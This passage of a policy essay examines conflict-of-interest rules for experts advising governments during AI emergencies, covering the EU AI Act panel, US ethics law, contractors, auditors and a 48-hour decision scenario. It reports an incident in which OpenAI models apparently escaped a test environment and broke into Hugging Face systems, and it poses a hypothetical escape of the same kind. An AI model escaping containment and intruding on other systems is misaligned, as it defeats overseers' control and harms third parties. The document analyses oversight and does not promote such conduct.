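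The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but it can't order a company to do anything. More than half the members must agree to the alert, which means at least 31 when all 60 seats are full. The AI Office can ask for more evidence. Once it has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. If the panel needs a company's documents, a third of its members must support the request, which the AI Office also has two weeks to process.

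The European Commission seems to have found enough qualified people. It opened applications in June 2025 and received hundreds (Zenner, 2025, *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). It appointed all 60 panel members on June 1, 2026. Most work at universities, according to the Commission. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Others test models professionally, such as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI.

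Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had worried that national quotas would crowd out specialists. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Nationals of these countries took 49 seats, one more than the minimum. That left 11 for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The panel may have lost some expertise because of the quotas, but the Commission appointed the kind of outside testers Zenner had wanted.

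The independence rule covers jobs and contracts but does not mention shares, although owning them would disqualify someone at EMA. A former OpenAI employee who still owned OpenAI stock would have to declare it, and the Commission would then have to decide whether she could be impartial.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to subtler ties. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, so the Commission could not manage every conflict. Zenner thought such ties acceptable if enough panel members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial. That is a reasonable way to get good advice, but it may not protect a decision in court. In March 2024, a drug company won a case over the impartiality of experts the European Medicines Agency had consulted, and the agency said that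 this and other rulings had forced it to change its policy. An AI company could use the same argument to overturn an order against it.

The panel faced its first test in July 2026, when it was only weeks old. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). The panel held a special meeting on such incidents on October 9. By late November it had contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed. These are good questions for an investigation, but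 they came too late to help contain the incident.

### The insider as an official

A government that wants an insider's judgment as well as her testimony can make her a regular employee. She sells the shares that create a conflict, defers the tax with a certificate of divestiture, and gets a published waiver for anything she can't sell. The nearest precedent is Henry Paulson, who sold his Goldman Sachs shares before the financial crisis forced him to deal with the bank.

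New officials may work for up to 90 days while they disclose their finances and resolve any conflicts, according to the Office of Representative Larson's *Ending DOGE Conflicts Act*. This bill, a response to Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive, would bar certain employees from working until they had finished. It would also move the review from their own agency to the Office of Government Ethics. That would close a gap, but in an AI emergency it would shut out anyone the government had not already vetted. As a compromise, the government could let a new recruit answer questions as a witness from the first hour but join the decision only after she had sold her shares.

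An appointee from a developer may not be able to sell her shares in it. Suppose she owns $20 million of stock in a developer that has just gone public, and trading restrictions let her sell only $2 million at once. If halting the company's model would reduce its share price by 5 percent, she would lose $900,000 on the rest. A waiver for a conflict of that size would be hard to defend in public. Appointing people from developers therefore works better when their stakes are small or when the government can make the appointment months ahead.

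Congress could extend the tax deferral to special government employees and require agencies to publish waivers without waiting for a request. A 2025 Senate bill would require publication of special government employees' waivers and create a searchable public database of these employees, according to LegiPlex's *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (2025). The House version would also list how many days each employee had served, according to congress.wiki's *SEER Act of 2025* (2025). That count would help settle disputes like the one over David Sacks's 130-day limit.

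### Conflict rules for contractors

Stricter rules for officials do little good if an agency can avoid them by hiring the same person as a contractor. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends ways to improve how government works, raised this problem nine years before Operation Warp Speed. Its *Compliance Standards for Government Contractor Employees* (Recommendation 2011-3, 2011) noted that no law stopped a contractor's employee from steering business to a company whose shares he owned.

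ACUS proposed standard contract clauses for high-risk work, which included giving "significant substantive input relevant to agency decision-making". That phrase describes Slaoui's job well. Under the clauses, a contractor would certify either that no employee who could influence the government had a conflict of interest or that it would keep employees with conflicts off the work. The contractor would also have to report misconduct, and the agency could end the contract if the contractor failed to comply.

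But ACUS made the clauses optional, partly because it worried about the cost to contractors and agencies, so HHS could have left them out of Slaoui's contract. The binding rule the government published in the Federal Register (2011) that November covered only contractors' staff who help agencies buy things.

The Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act, which Democrats introduced in June 2020, would have gone further. Its text, in the U.S. Senate's *Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act of 2020* (2020), covered pandemic contracts worth more than $150,000, so it would have included the one under which Slaoui served. It worked as follows:

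1. The Office of Government Ethics would write conflict-of-interest rules within 60 days.
2. Each contractor would certify, under penalty of perjury, that it and its staff had no conflicts, or explain how it would deal with them.
3. It would post its plan on its website, and a federal ethics official could reject the plan.
4. Anyone who took a substantial part in a pandemic program, including by giving advice, would have to resolve any conflict to an ethics official's satisfaction or get a waiver.

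HHS might still have hired Slaoui while he kept his shares, because the government's interest could justify a conflict-of-interest waiver. But an ethics official would have had to approve the arrangement.

The bill would probably have come too late for GSK's award. If Congress had passed it on June 1, the day senators introduced it, the 60 days would have ended on July 31, when the government announced the award. The agency would have had to add the new rules to an existing contract only when it next amended that contract. The bill never left committee, according to LegiScan's *Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act of 2020* (2020). A permanent law would avoid this delay because the rules would already exist when an emergency began. Treasury's rescue program showed that contractors could then complete a conflict review in about ten business days. That is fast for a contract but too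 slow for the first days of an AI emergency.

The 2025 bills mostly concern special government employees, whose role became controversial because of Musk and Sacks. Besides the waiver bill, one would enforce the 130-day limit and release some financial disclosures, according to Congress Docket's *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025* (2025). Another would bar federal contracts and grants to companies that such employees own, according to Congress Docket's *No Federal Payments to Companies Controlled by Special Government Employees Act* (2025). Neither appears to have left committee. If Congress passed them without tightening the rules for contractors, an agency could still hire its expert through a consulting firm, as HHS did.

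### A reserve cleared in advance

Checking an expert's finances takes much less time if she has already disclosed them. The European Medicines Agency screens the interests of proposed committee members before it accepts their nominations. The European Commission keeps a reserve list of people who qualified for its AI panel but did not get a seat. They must update their declarations before joining the list. The Commission uses the list to replace members who leave, but a government could keep a similar one for emergencies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already allows a reserve of executives.

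A reserve for AI emergencies might include a few dozen researchers, security specialists and former employees of AI developers. Members would report their holdings every year, and an ethics officer would list the companies whose matters each member had to avoid. They would get security clearances and agree in advance what they would sell if the government called them up. Their employers would promise in writing that confidentiality agreements would not stop members from answering officials' questions. The preparation could take most of a year, mainly because of the clearances, but the government could then put members to work within hours.

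The reserve would need many people with no industry ties. Suppose 30 of its 40 members had ties, six to each of five developers. If one developer's model failed, excluding the six people tied to that developer would leave 34 members, but 24 of them would have ties to rivals, which might gain if the government halted the model. Only the ten members without industry ties would have no stake in the outcome. The same would be true if officials were considering a restriction on all five developers.

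Reviews also go out of date. Someone with no ties in January may accept a job at a developer in June, or start talking to one. EMA's rules partly address this. Members must report immediately if they intend to work for a company, even before they sign a contract, and the agency then stops them from taking part in its work. A reserve could adopt the same rule and ask members to confirm their interests again when it calls them up.

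### Public testers and outside auditors

A government with its own testers depends less on industry insiders' restraint. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI have both found weaknesses in companies' safeguards, so public testers can be useful without matching a developer's whole research staff. But building such a team takes years, and a government can easily weaken it. CAISSI, for example, has lacked a permanent director for months and no longer publishes its research. The EU has also faced criticism over the pace and resources of its AI enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

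Outside auditors could give the government more people who know a developer's systems. According to Reuters, the six companies that made promises to the White House are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

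The developers will also pay their auditors. If a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years, a damaging report could cost the auditor up to $50 million in future fees. The auditor's staff might also hope to work for the developer one day. An honest auditor may resist both pressures, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it had.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are hired can help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a field experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't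 show how much the change in payment mattered by itself.

The US government could do something similar by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that the companies contribute to. It could also require auditors to send their findings to the government and the company at the same time. Even then, an auditor that had approved a developer's safeguards shortly before they failed would have a reason to defend its own report. In an emergency, officials should treat that auditor, like the developer, as a source of information with a stake in the outcome.

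### A model failure with 48 hours to decide

Suppose a developer tells the US government at 9 a.m. on a Monday that one of its models has escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's computers. A version that the developer has already released may have the same weakness. Officials have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to decide whether to leave the released model alone, restrict it or take it off the market. If the government had prepared, the two days might go like this:

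| Time | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. to noon | Hand over the logs, explain the failure and give testers access to the model | The developer's engineers, as witnesses |
| Monday, noon to 3 p.m. | Record the interests of everyone who gives advice, including other companies that call | An ethics officer |
| Monday, 3 p.m. to Tuesday, 6 p.m. | Try to reproduce the failure in the test model, the released model and rivals' models | CAISSI, the NSA and reservists without industry ties |
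| Tuesday, 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. | Answer the testers' questions, then leave | The developer's engineers, its auditor and an expert from a rival |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. to Wednesday, 7 a.m. | Write a short assessment that separates confirmed facts from the developer's assurances | The testers |
| Wednesday, 7 a.m. to 9 a.m. | Decide and sign the order | One named official with no stake in any AI company |

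The government would publish the order the same day, with its legal basis, a general description of the danger, and the names and stakes of the companies and experts it had consulted. It could keep the method of attack secret until the developer had fixed the flaw. In the Fable case, the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and it has not named all the companies that called.

Testing rivals' models can show whether they have the same weakness, in which case halting one company's model may do little good. It also reduces the advantage a rival could gain by exaggerating the problem.

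Some of the designs would help little in these 48 hours. An EU-style alert could take two weeks to process, although the Commission can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model. An insider who still had shares to sell could serve only as a witness. A contractor could help with the testing only if the government had already reviewed its conflicts of interest.

Officials would probably still be uncertain on Wednesday morning, so a short order would be safer than a permanent one. Suppose a halt would cost the public $10 million a day and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. A five-day halt would cost $50 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the attack. Officials could act without settling whether the true risk was 2 percent or 5 percent. The order would expire after five days unless the same official renewed it in writing,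 with new evidence. Officials might still renew it out of habit, since nobody wants to be responsible for lifting a halt too early.

All of this depends on the developer reporting the failure. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident, and Herbosch and a coauthor argue that the AI Act required it to, but that the law may not cover future cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also describes doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the existing rules are adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A clear duty to report within hours would remove the doubt about what the law requires and place very little burden on an honest company.

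### Would strict rules leave the post empty?

Regulators take this objection seriously. When EMA revised its rules about a decade ago, Applied Clinical Trials quoted its chief policy adviser as saying that "an overly-rigid approach may limit the availability of expertise". The European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, later warned that strict readings of the current policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA's members employ or pay many of these experts, so it has an interest in looser rules. But expertise on FDA committees fell after Congress limited waivers, which suggests that the concern is real.

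The rules make some jobs harder to fill than others. The official who signs the order needs good judgment and enough technical knowledge to question the testers, but she doesn't need to have built the model, so there should be plenty of candidates without a stake. Witnesses don't have to be independent. Testers are the hardest to find, because they need both independence and recent technical skill. The EU's success in filling 60 seats is encouraging, but those are part-time posts with months to prepare. It is harder to find people who can leave their jobs at a few hours' notice and test a model through the night.

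A strict rule will occasionally exclude someone the government badly needs. Warren and her colleagues accepted this in an October 2020 letter, in which they told Slaoui he should not serve if he was "unwilling or unable" to resolve his conflicts (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). In a long program such as Warp Speed, losing a gifted leader could do far more harm than a biased contract. The loss is smaller in a 48-hour decision, because an insider who is excluded from it can still tell officials everything she knows.

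### Is the separation real?

Critics can fairly say that advice and decision aren't really separate if only the adviser understands the subject. Warp Speed's board is not known to have rejected any of Slaoui's proposals, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that people rely too heavily on advice even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. An official who heard only from a developer's engineers for two days would probably follow their recommendation, even if they left the room before she decided.

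Advising is better separated from deciding when someone else can test the adviser's claims. After the Fable jailbreak, for example, a tester with Amazon's report could have checked Anthropic's claim about its weaker Haiku 4.5 model in an afternoon, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. If a developer says that nobody has used a flaw in an attack, government testers can search the logs, though they would need the developer's help to read them and might not notice if some were missing.

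Other claims are harder to check. If the engineers say they can repair a model in a week, or that a strange behavior will not recur, officials have to rely partly on the engineers' judgment. An expert from a rival company can offer a second opinion with the opposite bias, which is useful when the two companies disagree about one model. It is less useful when the government is deciding whether to restrict the whole industry, since both companies would prefer that it did not. In such cases the developers would still strongly influence the decision, and the testers should tell the official which parts of the assessment they could not confirm.

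A government could also record what each developer recommended and what officials did. An inspector general could then compare each recommendation with the testers' findings and see whether officials had ever overruled a developer when the findings contradicted the advice. The record alone would not be enough, because officials might have followed a developer's advice every time only because it was good.
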